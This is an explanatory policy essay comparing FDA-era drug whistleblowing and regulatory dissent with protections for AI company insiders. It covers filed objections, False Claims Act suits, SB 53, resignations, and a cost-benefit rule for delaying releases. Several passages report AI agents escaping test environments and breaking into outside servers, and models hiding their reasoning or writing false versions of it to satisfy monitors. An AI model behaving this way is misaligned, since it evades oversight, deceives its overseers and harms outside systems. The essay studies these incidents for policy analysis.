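No frontier AI company has published a rule that gives its testers the equivalent of the FDA's file: a signed objection that nobody can remove, a written answer from whoever overrules it, and publication of both with the model. A system card normally gives the company's conclusion without reporting any dissent, so if three of ten testers had recommended a delay, a reader would usually have no way to know.

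Some companies have adopted parts of this. OpenAI said in its April 2025 safety framework that it would document the decisions and reasoning of its Safety Advisory Group, and that employees could request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. Employees can therefore learn why the group made its decision, but the framework gives them no right to attach a dissent or receive a reply. OpenAI did acknowledge its testers' unease about the flattering GPT-4o update, but only after withdrawing the update, and without naming the testers or publishing what they had written.

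Anthropic came closer in October 2025, when it published a report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 model might sabotage the company's work, together with separate critiques by an internal team and by METR, the independent evaluator. Both reviewers broadly accepted the conclusion but disagreed with parts of the argument, and readers could see where. But the model had been on sale since May, so the critiques could not affect its release, and it was Anthropic's choice to commission and publish them.

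An external evaluator can publish a disagreement only if its contract allows. When METR released its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. An FDA reviewer does not need a drug company's permission to criticise its product in the agency's file.

Secrecy is a weak reason for leaving minority views out of a system card altogether. The FDA redacts manufacturing details from the eteplirsen file but still publishes the argument about whether the drug works. An AI company could likewise redact the sensitive details in a tester's objection and publish the rest.

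Time is a more serious obstacle. The FDA's agency-level appeal can take 90 days, and by then an AI company may have replaced the model in dispute. A signed one-page objection, with a reply due before launch, would take the company a day or two. It would probably change few decisions, if the FDA's experience is a guide. But if the model later caused the harm a tester had described, investigators would know what the executive who approved the release had read beforehand and why she went ahead. An executive who expected that would have a reason to read the objection carefully.

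## Taking a concern to courts, legislators and the press

A signed objection in a company's files helps the public only if someone outside the company can obtain it. Cheryl Eckard and Dinesh Thakur took their evidence to the FDA and then sued under the False Claims Act. AI insiders have mostly gone to the press or posted their warnings online, partly because they have fewer legal options.

### How a False Claims Act suit works

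A person who knows that a company has defrauded the federal government can sue on the government's behalf. Her lawyer files the complaint under seal, so neither the company nor the public learns of it, and gives the Justice Department a written account of her evidence. The department has 60 days to investigate, but judges routinely extend the deadline, often by years. During that time the department can demand documents and sworn testimony from the company.

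The department then decides whether to join the suit. If it joins, it runs the case, and the whistleblower receives 15% to 25% of the money recovered. If it declines, she can continue alone and receive 25% to 30% if she wins, but most of the money recovered under the Act comes from cases the department has joined. A company that loses owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for every false claim. If the company punished the whistleblower, a court can order it to give her back her job, pay double her lost wages and cover her legal costs. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida held that such private suits are unconstitutional, a view that several appeals courts had already rejected.

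The Act suited drug company insiders because Medicare and Medicaid, the public health programmes for older and poorer Americans, pay for so many prescriptions. If a factory ships drugs that do not meet their specifications, each prescription the programmes pay for can count as a false claim. Eckard therefore had to show that the government had paid for something it did not get, but she did not have to prove that GSK's tablets had injured anyone.

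Suing was a slow way to deal with a danger. Seven years passed between Eckard's call to the FDA and the settlement, and almost eight between Thakur's first letter to regulators and Ranbaxy's guilty plea. The seal also stops a whistleblower from discussing her suit in public during the investigation. The FDA could still act on what it knew, as it did at Cidra, but patients could learn nothing from a sealed complaint.

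### Why the Act fits AI safety poorly

The Act does not apply when a company sells a dangerous AI model to private customers, because the company has not taken money from the government. It could apply if the government buys the model. *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026) reports that the Department of Defense has agreed with major technology companies to run commercial AI on classified networks. If one of those companies told the department that its model had passed a security test when it had failed, an employee who knew could sue.

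There is a precedent in ordinary software. In 2008 James Glenn, who worked for a Cisco distributor in Denmark, warned Cisco that hackers could take over its video surveillance system. Cisco kept selling the system to US government agencies. Glenn sued in 2011, and Cisco settled for $8.6 million in 2019. An AI company would replace its model many times during a lawsuit that long.

Damages under the Act also depend on what the government paid, not on how much harm the flaw could do, which makes them a poor measure for AI safety. Suppose an agency pays $2 million for a model because of a false test result. Even if a court counts the whole sum as lost, triple damages come to $6 million, and the whistleblower receives between $0.9 million and $1.5 million. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing OpenAI shares worth more than that. The whistleblower must also show that the lie mattered to the decision to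 pay, which is hard if the agency keeps using the model after it learns the truth.

If an AI company lies to investors, an employee can also report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) reports that the SEC had paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion since 2012. Anthropic has recently gone public, and *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company warned investors in its filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks". After a warning that broad, an employee could hardly argue that Anthropic had hidden the danger in general, but she could still report a specific falsehood, such as an invented test result.

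### What each outside route offers

| Route | Speed | Protection for the insider | Technical competence | Power to obtain documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False Claims Act suit | Usually years | Secrecy at first, then strong remedies for retaliation | Judge and jury rely on experts hired by each side | Official demands during the investigation, court-ordered disclosure later |
| Federal agency | Weeks to a first demand, months or years to a result | Depends on the subject of the report | High at the FDA for drugs, less developed for AI | Subpoena or similar order |
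| Congress | Weeks to a hearing, years to a law | Patchy for company staff | Few specialists, but committees can call experts | Subpoena, if the majority agrees |
| Press | Days to weeks | Little in law, though a reporter can conceal a name | Depends on the reporter and outside experts | None |

Going to the press works best when a claim is simple and the insider has the proof. The complaint about OpenAI's exit agreements met both conditions, and the company backed down within days of Vox's report. A reporter can do much less with a disputed test result, because the company can refuse to release the data.

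Courts can order a company to hand over its data and emails. Lawsuits against Merck produced the memo about the three missing heart attacks, but only five years after the VIGOR paper appeared. Congress can hold a hearing sooner than a lawsuit can produce documents. David Graham testified to the Senate seven weeks after Vioxx was withdrawn. An FDA official challenged his figures at the same hearing, which gave senators a better idea of the figures' weaknesses than a news report would have.

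A member of Congress without a majority can ask a company for documents but cannot compel it to produce them. In September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face break-in and asked for answers by 1 October (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Such a letter has no legal force unless a subpoena follows. Democrats won both houses in November and have promised many subpoenas (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but they do not take control of the committees until January. Some of the incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special committee on AI because it would reduce their committees' jurisdiction.

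The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can already demand documents and testimony. In October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent security incidents and safeguards, and it later demanded that Anthropic executives testify. Anthropic had told investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny. The company was in court with the Pentagon at the time, so an employee who wanted a flaw fixed might have hesitated to give evidence to an administration that she thought wanted to punish her employer.

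An insider can sometimes tell authorities that a document exists without handing it over. Alexander Walker only had to tell the FDA that Bayer had a report on Trasylol, and the agency asked for it. Someone at an AI company could likewise tell a committee or agency with subpoena power about a document, which would break fewer confidentiality rules than copying files for a reporter.

### The law for AI insiders in December 2026

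No US federal law was written to protect AI insiders. Those in the US depend on state laws, and those in Europe depend on a directive that has applied to AI only since August.

| Law | Who is covered | Which disclosures count | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Any employee in California | Suspected violations of any law or regulation | Government, or inside the company |
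| California SB 53 | Frontier AI employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, or someone in the company with power over the employee or the problem |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees, former employees and some contractors | Violations of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisor or public body |
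| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Any employee in Illinois | Violations of law, or a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety | Government, or inside the company |
| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act | Workers, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | Inside the company or to authorities; the public in limited cases |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Employees and former employees; contractors too in a later version | Violations of law, a substantial and specific danger, or security holes that could let outsiders steal a model | Government officials, or inside the company |

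California matters most because most frontier companies have their headquarters there. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come about in one of a few listed ways, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* gives the example of a model that offers excellent advice on conventional explosives. An earlier draft of the law did not cover that case, and the final version probably doesn't either. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened other safeguards.

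SB 53 also helps insiders indirectly, by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and forbidding them from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Breaking either rule is now illegal, so the older Labor Code section should protect any employee in California who reports a violation, including the engineers whom SB 53's own whistleblower clause leaves out.

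SB 53 also makes retaliation easier to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of opposing a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Under SB 53, if a covered employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

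The EU directive is broader. Since 2 August 2026 it has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and the European Commission's AI Office runs an online channel for anonymous reports. The directive is the only law in the table that protects people who go public, though only under certain conditions, such as when the authorities have failed to act on a report within three months (six in some cases) or the danger is imminent. But a researcher in San Francisco could find it hard to enforce European rules against her American employer.

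Senator Chuck Grassley, who had investigated the FDA's treatment of Graham and Mosholder, introduced the federal bill in May 2025. It would cancel any contract term that waives its protections and bar companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Congress was still working on the defence bill at the start of December.

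A federal law could also leave insiders with less protection than they have now if Congress pairs it with a ban on state AI laws. Transparency International U.S. (2025) joined other groups in a letter that supported Grassley's bill but opposed any such pairing. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October 2026 would have overridden some state laws, including SB 53. After criticism from safety advocates, the company said it would revise that language.

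### Dangers that break no law

Drug insiders could usually name a law their company had broken, because selling adulterated drugs and lying to the FDA are both crimes. As federal employees, Graham and Mosholder were also protected when reporting a substantial and specific danger, even if it broke no law. Most private employees in the United States lack that protection, and few safety rules apply to AI companies.

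Sayidali and colleagues consider a hypothetical OpenAI employee who noticed that the company's agents could get out of their test environment and told a government agency before the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. They find it unclear whether the law would have protected her. SB 53 would have covered a safety employee in California only if she had reason to expect harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion, or a violation of SB 53 itself. An engineer on another team would have needed to point to a violation of the law. The Labor Code might have protected her if OpenAI had broken its own framework, but she would have had to know that before she reported the problem.

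Trade secret law leaves the same gap. Since 2016 federal law has let people reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law. An employer could in theory sue an employee who explains a lawful but dangerous training method to an agency.

Lawmakers have some reason not to protect every disclosure. LawAI points out that a law without limits would let a competitor hire someone to take a model's design. Grassley's bill addresses this by protecting only reports made to officials or within the company, and only those about "substantial and specific" dangers. Bullock and Arnold note that it would probably not cover speculative fears about the future, or disclosures to the press or campaign groups. Most of what AI insiders have said publicly since 2024 would therefore remain unprotected even if the bill passed.

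### The Right to Warn letter

The open letter that Kokotajlo and others published in June 2024 asked for more than any US law now offers. The signatories wanted companies to accept four commitments:

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
- to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation;
- to let staff discuss risks publicly if they protect trade secrets;
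- not to punish employees who reveal confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Six of the 13 signatories stayed anonymous, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The company replied that it was proud of its safety record, that it agreed debate was important, and that it already had an anonymous hotline.

The letter had more effect on the law than on any particular model. Bullock and Arnold think the row over OpenAI's contracts, which led to the letter, helped persuade lawmakers that AI staff needed protection. Grassley's bill and SB 53 both followed within 16 months. But the letter's last request was that an employee be allowed to go public if the other channels failed, and OpenAI's policy on raising concerns did not grant it. This is also the hardest request for a company to accept, because the employee would decide for herself whether those channels had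 failed.

### The resignations of Jacob Coxon and David Robinson

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". News reports of his posts mention no failed test or hidden document. According to KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'*, the posts drew attention after Evan Hubinger, a more senior researcher still at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. KSL reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone over the next decade at under 10%, while the Center for AI Safety's newsletter put his estimate above 10%. Hubinger added that current models posed little risk.

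Anthropic replied that it had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks" and that its safeguards were among the strongest in the industry. Nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies had already given the same warning in July, when they signed a letter asking the US government to regulate AI and slow it down.

Within the next three weeks, Dario Amodei published an essay that called on the industry to slow down and promised outside evaluators a place inside Anthropic (*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Sam Altman matched the promise the same day. On 25 September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. On 29 September the heads of six companies signed an accord with President Trump that commits participants to use external auditors and have an independent committee review their findings.

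Coxon's influence is clearest in Congress, where people close to the talks told Semafor that his resignation was the main motive for a bipartisan Senate bill. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the election. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other safety bills. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation and that Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax.

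The companies had other reasons to act. Throughout that month they were disclosing that their agents had broken into or probed outside systems, including US government websites in OpenAI's case. Officials could investigate these incidents, whereas Coxon had offered a judgement about the future. His resignation probably drew more attention to the incidents, but it is impossible to say whether OpenAI would have paused without it.

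David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned at the start of October with an essay in *The Atlantic*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) summarises his argument that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", and that its mistakes would become more dangerous as its models improved. He cited OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. He described his former colleagues as clever, hardworking people who tried to choose well, so his complaint was about how the company operated. He later told NPR that its "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

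Robinson's account was easier to check than Coxon's because it referred to incidents that OpenAI had admitted. A few days before his essay, *The New York Times* had also reported that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. If that is right, the executives had overridden a specific warning about a problem that later occurred. The FTC's October subpoenas covered the same kind of incident, though no public evidence connects them to Robinson.

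### The anonymous accounts of November 2026

On 24 November Axios published *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), citing more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest unreleased models. In internal tests, some of these models had hidden their reasoning or written a false version of it to satisfy human monitors. Some sources thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

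OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. It also mentioned a pretraining delay, apparently the one Amodei announced six days later, so the company had evidently decided on the delay before the article appeared.

With so many sources, the story is unlikely to rest on one person's grudge. But the article leaves out how many of them were employees, which models were involved and what the test results were. A reader cannot tell whether the deception occurred in half of the tests or in one of a thousand. Anonymity made it safer to talk when OpenAI had just dismissed three safety researchers after a leak inquiry, but it also removed the details an outside expert would need to judge the claim. A committee with subpoena power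 could ask both companies for the test results while protecting the sources.

### Whether safety staff should stay

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies. A resignation deprives a company of skills it needs and makes it harder for executives to cite their safety team as proof of good intentions. It also ends the employee's financial interest in the company's success, at least if she gives up her shares.

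Leaving has drawbacks too. After Rajinder Kumar resigned from Ranbaxy, the fraud continued and Thakur lost his protector. Graham stayed at the FDA, where he could finish his study of Vioxx and describe firsthand how managers had treated it. Someone who leaves an AI company immediately loses access to its newest models, and what she knows about the old ones may be out of date within months. Her replacement may also be less worried. Anthropic's history can support the case for leaving or for staying, since its founders left OpenAI over safety and built a company that Coxon then accused of joining the same race.

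Hubinger's choice suggests that an employee can sometimes speak out without resigning. He confirmed the substance of Coxon's warning under his own name, and his seniority gave it weight that a junior researcher's resignation lacked. But he criticised the direction of the whole industry, as Amodei was also willing to do. An employee who wants to reveal that a particular model failed a particular test has no such protection from her chief executive and little from the law.

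Former employees can still help an investigation. A confidentiality agreement does not excuse a witness from answering a congressional subpoena, so from January a committee could question Coxon and Robinson under oath about what they saw, and then demand the records from their former employers.

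## How often the dissenters were right

The dissenters in the best-known drug cases were mostly right, but that is partly why the cases became well known. If Vioxx had proved harmless, few people would remember that an FDA scientist worried about it. The same bias affects what outsiders know about AI companies. OpenAI would have had little reason to mention its testers' unease about the GPT-4o update if the update had gone well. Managers therefore cannot use famous cases to estimate how likely the next warning is to be correct.

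Working out how often dissenters were right requires listing their warnings before the outcomes are known, then following up every one. In written testimony for a Senate hearing in November 2004, David Graham said he had recommended withdrawing 12 drugs and that only two, Accutane and Arava, were still on sale. But he had helped bring about several of those withdrawals, so the count partly measures his influence. The same hearing produced a better test by accident.

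### The five drugs Graham named

Graham told the senators that at least five drugs then on sale needed a serious look "to see whether or not they belong there". When Senator Jeff Bingaman asked which ones, Graham named them, according to the Senate Finance Committee's record of the hearing. The manufacturers and Graham's superior at the FDA disputed his assessment, the Los Angeles Times (2004) reported. The next day the agency declared all five drugs "safe and effective" (Time, 2004), so both sides had taken public positions on the same drugs.

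| Drug and use | Graham's concern | Later evidence | What happened to the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accutane (isotretinoin), severe acne | Birth defects, with weak controls on prescribing | The harm was already certain; some women still became pregnant on the drug under tighter rules | The FDA made a patient registry compulsory in 2006. Roche dropped the brand in 2009, citing generic competition and the cost of lawsuits; generic versions remain |
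| Bextra (valdecoxib), pain | "Disturbing evidence" like that on Vioxx | In a trial after heart surgery, 2.0% of patients had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, against 0.5% on placebo; the drug also caused severe skin reactions | Safety withdrawal in April 2005, at the FDA's request |
| Crestor (rosuvastatin), cholesterol | Kidney failure, and more severe muscle injury than with similar drugs | Muscle risk about the same as with similar drugs; some evidence of slightly more kidney problems | Label changes in 2005; still on sale |
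| Meridia (sibutramine), weight loss | Raised blood pressure and strokes, while few patients took it long enough to benefit | In a trial of about 9,800 high-risk patients, 11.4% had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, against 10.0% on placebo | Safety withdrawal in October 2010, at the FDA's request |
| Serevent (salmeterol), asthma | More deaths from asthma | 13 asthma deaths against 3 on placebo among 26,355 patients; later trials found no extra serious events when patients also inhaled a steroid | Stayed on sale; in 2010 the FDA ruled out using it alone for asthma |

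Two of the five drugs left the market for safety reasons, Bextra within five months of the hearing and Meridia within six years. Accutane does not count as a third because other companies kept selling the same ingredient. At the 2.7% withdrawal rate that Sandra Kweder cited at the same hearing, five drugs picked at random would include two or more withdrawals less than 1% of the time, so Graham's judgement was better than chance. But five drugs are too few to estimate a rate reliably, and the 95% confidence interval for two out of five runs from 5% to 85%.

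If we count real harms instead of withdrawals, Graham was right about four of his five drugs, but two of the four were hardly predictions. Doctors had known for two decades that Accutane caused birth defects, and the FDA had put a boxed warning about asthma deaths on Serevent in 2003. Graham complained that the controls on Accutane did not work. He said the severe acne it treats is five times as common in men, yet women received about half the prescriptions. At the time, doctors certified that a patient was not pregnant by putting a yellow sticker on the prescription, and nobody checked. The FDA replaced that system within 16 months of his complaint.

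Graham was mostly wrong about Crestor. In a 17,802-person trial published in 2008, it cut heart attacks, strokes and related events by 44%. If the FDA had removed it from the market in 2004, patients could have taken other statins, but some would have lost a more potent drug for a poor reason.

The FDA's blanket reassurance was less accurate than Graham's list, since the agency later asked for two of the five drugs to be withdrawn and tightened the rules on two more. The agency had also been warned about Meridia earlier. Graham told the senators that two years before, his managers had made his team delete a conclusion questioning whether the drug should stay on the market.

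### Avandia and John Buse

Avandia (rosiglitazone), a pill for type 2 diabetes, is a harder case to judge. Its critics said it caused both heart failure and heart attacks, and the evidence is much stronger for heart failure.

John Buse, a diabetes specialist at the University of North Carolina, warned about Avandia's heart risk at two medical conferences in 1999, the year SmithKline Beecham (later part of GSK) launched the drug. He had compared the serious events listed on slides from the FDA's approval hearing. The Senate Finance Committee's *The Intimidation of Dr. John Buse and the Diabetes Drug Avandia* (2007) quotes company emails headed "Avandia Renegade", in which executives discussed suing him or complaining to his superiors. The company's head of research, Tachi Yamada, phoned Buse's department chairman. Buse wrote to Yamada, "Please call off the dogs", and signed a letter of clarification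 that the company had prepared.

Company staff called this the "retraction letter" and discussed sharing it with financial analysts. One analyst firm agreed to remove a question about cardiovascular events from its assessment of Avandia. Buse stayed quiet in public, but in March 2000 he warned the FDA commissioner that the drug might harm the heart. In 2005 he told a colleague he was embarrassed to have "caved in". GSK at first called the Senate's allegations "absolutely false". It later said that "perhaps we could have handled interactions with Dr. Buse better", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *GlaxoSmithKline Tried to Silence the Scientist Who Exposed the Dangers*.

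Buse took speaking fees from Takeda, which sold the rival drug Actos, and he admitted that he had lacked detailed data. In 1999 he had also urged the FDA not to withdraw an older diabetes drug, Rezulin, over liver damage, but the agency withdrew it a year later. He was not worried enough about Rezulin but had good reason to worry about its successor, so a dissenter's record on one drug is a poor guide to their reliability on the next.

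### The heart failure warning

In February 2006 an evaluator in the FDA's safety office wrote a memo recommending a boxed warning about heart failure on Avandia. Rosemary Johann-Liang, the deputy director of the evaluator's division, approved it. *Grassley asks FDA to account for its response to scientific dissent* (2007), from Sen. Chuck Grassley's office, reports several sources' allegations that two senior people in the Office of New Drugs then reprimanded her director, who reprimanded her. The sources also alleged that she could no longer sign off on anything about Avandia and had to consult the director before recommending a boxed warning on any drug.

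A medical officer in the Office of New Drugs who had studied this class of drugs for about six years also favoured a boxed warning. In a letter reproduced in *FDA Panel Meeting on Avandia* (Kozeny, 2007), two senators wrote that the officer's managers took him or her off the heart safety review and brought in someone with no experience of the class.

The label already mentioned heart failure, so the dispute was about how prominent the warning should be. The Senate Finance Committee's *Sen. Grassley comments on his review of the actions* places the mention on line 351. The FDA gave heart failure a boxed warning in August 2007, 18 months after the memo, when Johann-Liang had already left the agency. Every major analysis since has found more heart failure on Avandia, so she was right about the risk.

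### The heart attack evidence

In May 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski published a meta-analysis that pooled 42 trials with 27,847 patients. They found that the odds of a heart attack were 1.43 times as high on Avandia (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98), and the odds of death from cardiovascular causes were 1.64 times as high (0.98 to 2.74).

These results are more fragile than they look. The table shows the heart attacks counted in the first figure, leaving out trials with none. DREAM and ADOPT were the two largest trials.

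| Trials | Avandia: heart attacks / patients | Comparison: heart attacks / patients |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller trials | 44 / about 10,300 (0.43%) | 22 / about 6,100 (0.36%) |
| DREAM | 15 / 2,635 (0.57%) | 9 / 2,634 (0.34%) |
| ADOPT | 27 / 1,456 (1.85%) | 41 / 2,895 (1.42%) |
| All | 86 / about 14,400 (0.60%) | 72 / about 11,600 (0.62%) |

Heart attacks were more common on Avandia in every row except the total. ADOPT lasted longest, so it had the most heart attacks per patient, and two-thirds of its patients were in the comparison groups. Adding everyone together therefore makes the comparison drugs look worse than they were. To avoid this, Nissen and Wolski compared patients only within each trial and then combined the comparisons:

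ln(odds ratio) = Σ(*O* − *E*) / Σ*V*

Here *O* is the number of heart attacks among patients on Avandia in a trial, *E* is the number expected if the drug had no effect, and *V* measures how much *O* would vary by chance. If a trial had 200 patients on Avandia, 100 in the comparison group, and three heart attacks in all, *E* would be 2.

This method is sound in principle, but its result depends on a few events spread across many small trials. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* describes a larger set of 54 Avandia trials. Nobody had a major cardiovascular event in 15 of them, and in 21 more such events occurred in only one group. *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk* notes that the increase in heart attacks was no longer statistically significant when other researchers used different corrections for sparse data.

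On 30 July 2007 FDA scientists told an advisory committee that Avandia had caused about 83,000 extra heart attacks. According to ABC News' *FDA Panel* (2007), 20 of the 23 advisers agreed that the drug increased heart risks, but 22 wanted to keep it on sale. The FDA added heart attacks to the boxed warning that November. In September 2010 it restricted Avandia to patients who could not control their diabetes with other medicines, and European regulators suspended the drug.

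### The RECORD trial and the 2013 reversal

GSK's best evidence came from RECORD, a long-term safety trial that European regulators had requested in 2000. According to *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes*, the trial's 4,447 patients took either Avandia with one older diabetes drug or two older drugs, for an average of five and a half years. Deaths and hospital stays from cardiovascular causes were equally common in both groups (a ratio of 0.99).

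Patients and doctors in RECORD knew who was taking Avandia, which could have influenced which events they reported. In 2010 Thomas Marciniak, an FDA reviewer, found heart problems in the case files of Avandia patients that the researchers had not counted. The FDA then required an independent re-examination, which the Duke Clinical Research Institute carried out. MDedge's *FDA lifts rosiglitazone prescribing restrictions* reports that Duke counted fewer cardiovascular deaths and strokes on Avandia but more heart attacks, and that the difference in heart attacks was not statistically significant.

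In June 2013, 20 of 26 advisers voted to loosen or remove the restrictions, though they still had concerns about the drug's safety, according to NEJM's blog. The FDA lifted most of the restrictions that November and ended the last special safety programme in 2015. It said the RECORD data "do not confirm" the 2007 signal, as quoted in the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013). RECORD did not refute the signal either, because its confidence interval for heart attacks includes the 43% increase that Nissen and Wolski reported.

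Joshua Wallach and colleagues' *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (2020) used individual patients' records that GSK had released. The records covered 33 trials and 21,156 patients, according to the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's piece of the same title.

| Evidence | Heart attack ratio (95% interval) | Heart failure ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
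| Nissen and Wolski's 42 trials (2007) | 1.43 (1.03 to 1.98) | Not analysed |
| Four trials pooled by another team (2007) | 1.42 (1.06 to 1.93) | 2.09 (1.52 to 2.88) |
| RECORD, final results (2009) | 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63) | 2.10 (1.35 to 3.27) |
| Patient records from 33 trials (2020) | 1.17 (0.92 to 1.51) | 1.54 (1.14 to 2.09) |

GSK can fairly say that nobody has proved Avandia causes heart attacks, and that patients who took it in RECORD did not die at a higher rate. If an estimate of extra heart attacks assumed a ratio of 1.43, using 1.17 instead would cut it by about 60%, and the number could be zero. The critics can reply that every estimate in the table is above 1, and that they were right about heart failure, which can also kill. They can also defend the 2010 restrictions based on the evidence available then. Actos worked in much the same way without the same sign of heart attacks,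 so most patients had an alternative.

None of this excuses how Buse and Johann-Liang were treated. If Buse had been able to argue his case openly in 1999, GSK might have faced pressure to run a large blinded trial while millions of patients were still starting the drug. By the time of the Duke review, few doctors prescribed it and nobody had much reason to pay for such a trial.

### The cost of the antidepressant warning

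A correct warning can also do harm. After Andrew Mosholder's analysis, the FDA issued a boxed warning about antidepressants for children, and the trials supported it. But Robert Temple, one of the FDA officials who had urged caution, feared that too strong a warning would cause deaths by discouraging treatment.

Christine Lu and colleagues tested this in the *BMJ* in 2014, using the records of 11 US health plans. In the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use was 31% lower among adolescents than the earlier trend predicted. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which the researchers used as a proxy for suicide attempts, were 22% higher, or about two more per 100,000 adolescents. The number of suicides did not change. Critics objected that these poisonings are a poor measure of suicide attempts, since many are accidental and many attempts involve other methods. They also cited other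 data that showed no rise.

In a 2024 *Health Affairs* review of the stronger studies, Stephen Soumerai and colleagues concluded that the warnings had reduced care for depression and increased both poisonings and suicides. The fall in treatment is fairly well established, but the effect on suicides is less certain because these studies compare trends over time, and news coverage, economic conditions and drug use changed in the same years.

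Mosholder and Temple could both have been right, because Mosholder's claim was about how the drugs affected children who took them, and Temple's was about how a warning would affect children who then went without them. A dissenter who is right about a risk may still recommend the wrong response to it.

### When a delay is worth its cost

A warning can justify a delay even if it is probably wrong. Suppose a tester at an AI company sees signs of a flaw in a model that is about to be released. Let *p* be the chance that she is right, *A* the harm that a delay would avoid if she is, and *D* the cost of the delay. The delay is worthwhile when

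*p* × *A* > *D*, which is the same as *p* > *D* / *A*.

If the delay costs $50 million and the flaw would do $2 billion of damage, the threshold is 50 / 2,000, or 2.5%. A company that delayed for 40 separate concerns, each with a 2.5% chance of being right, would spend $2 billion and on average prevent $2 billion of harm. It would break even with 39 false alarms out of 40. If the concerns had been even slightly more likely to be right, ignoring them would have been a mistake, even though managers might conclude from the same record that the testers always raise false alarms.

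The result depends on whose losses are counted. A delay costs the company revenue, but most of the harm from a bad product falls on other people. If the company expected to pay only $200 million of the $2 billion, its own threshold would be 25%, and its executives could sincerely think they were being careful. *D* should also include what users lose by waiting, as the antidepressant dispute shows.

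The rule also assumes that the delay prevents the harm. If the extra tests have only a 50% chance of finding a real flaw, the threshold doubles to 5%. This assumption matters most for the largest risks. If *A* is human extinction, the rule would forbid a release at almost any value of *p*. It is then more useful to ask how much a particular delay lowers the risk, which may be very little if competitors carry on.

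Irreversible harm is a reason to wait even when the estimated costs of delay and release are close. A company that delays by mistake can release the model a month later, but it cannot undo a death or recall a model after thieves have copied its weights. Comparing the two mistakes in dollars hides this difference.

Managers can also make a mistake by applying the rule to one concern at a time. Suppose five testers each report a different flaw with a 1% chance of being serious. None reaches the 2.5% threshold, but the chance that at least one flaw is serious is 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%, and one delay could allow time to test for all five. But if managers stop a launch for every vague worry, testers may report more of them and managers may stop reading the reports carefully, so *p* has to be an honest estimate.

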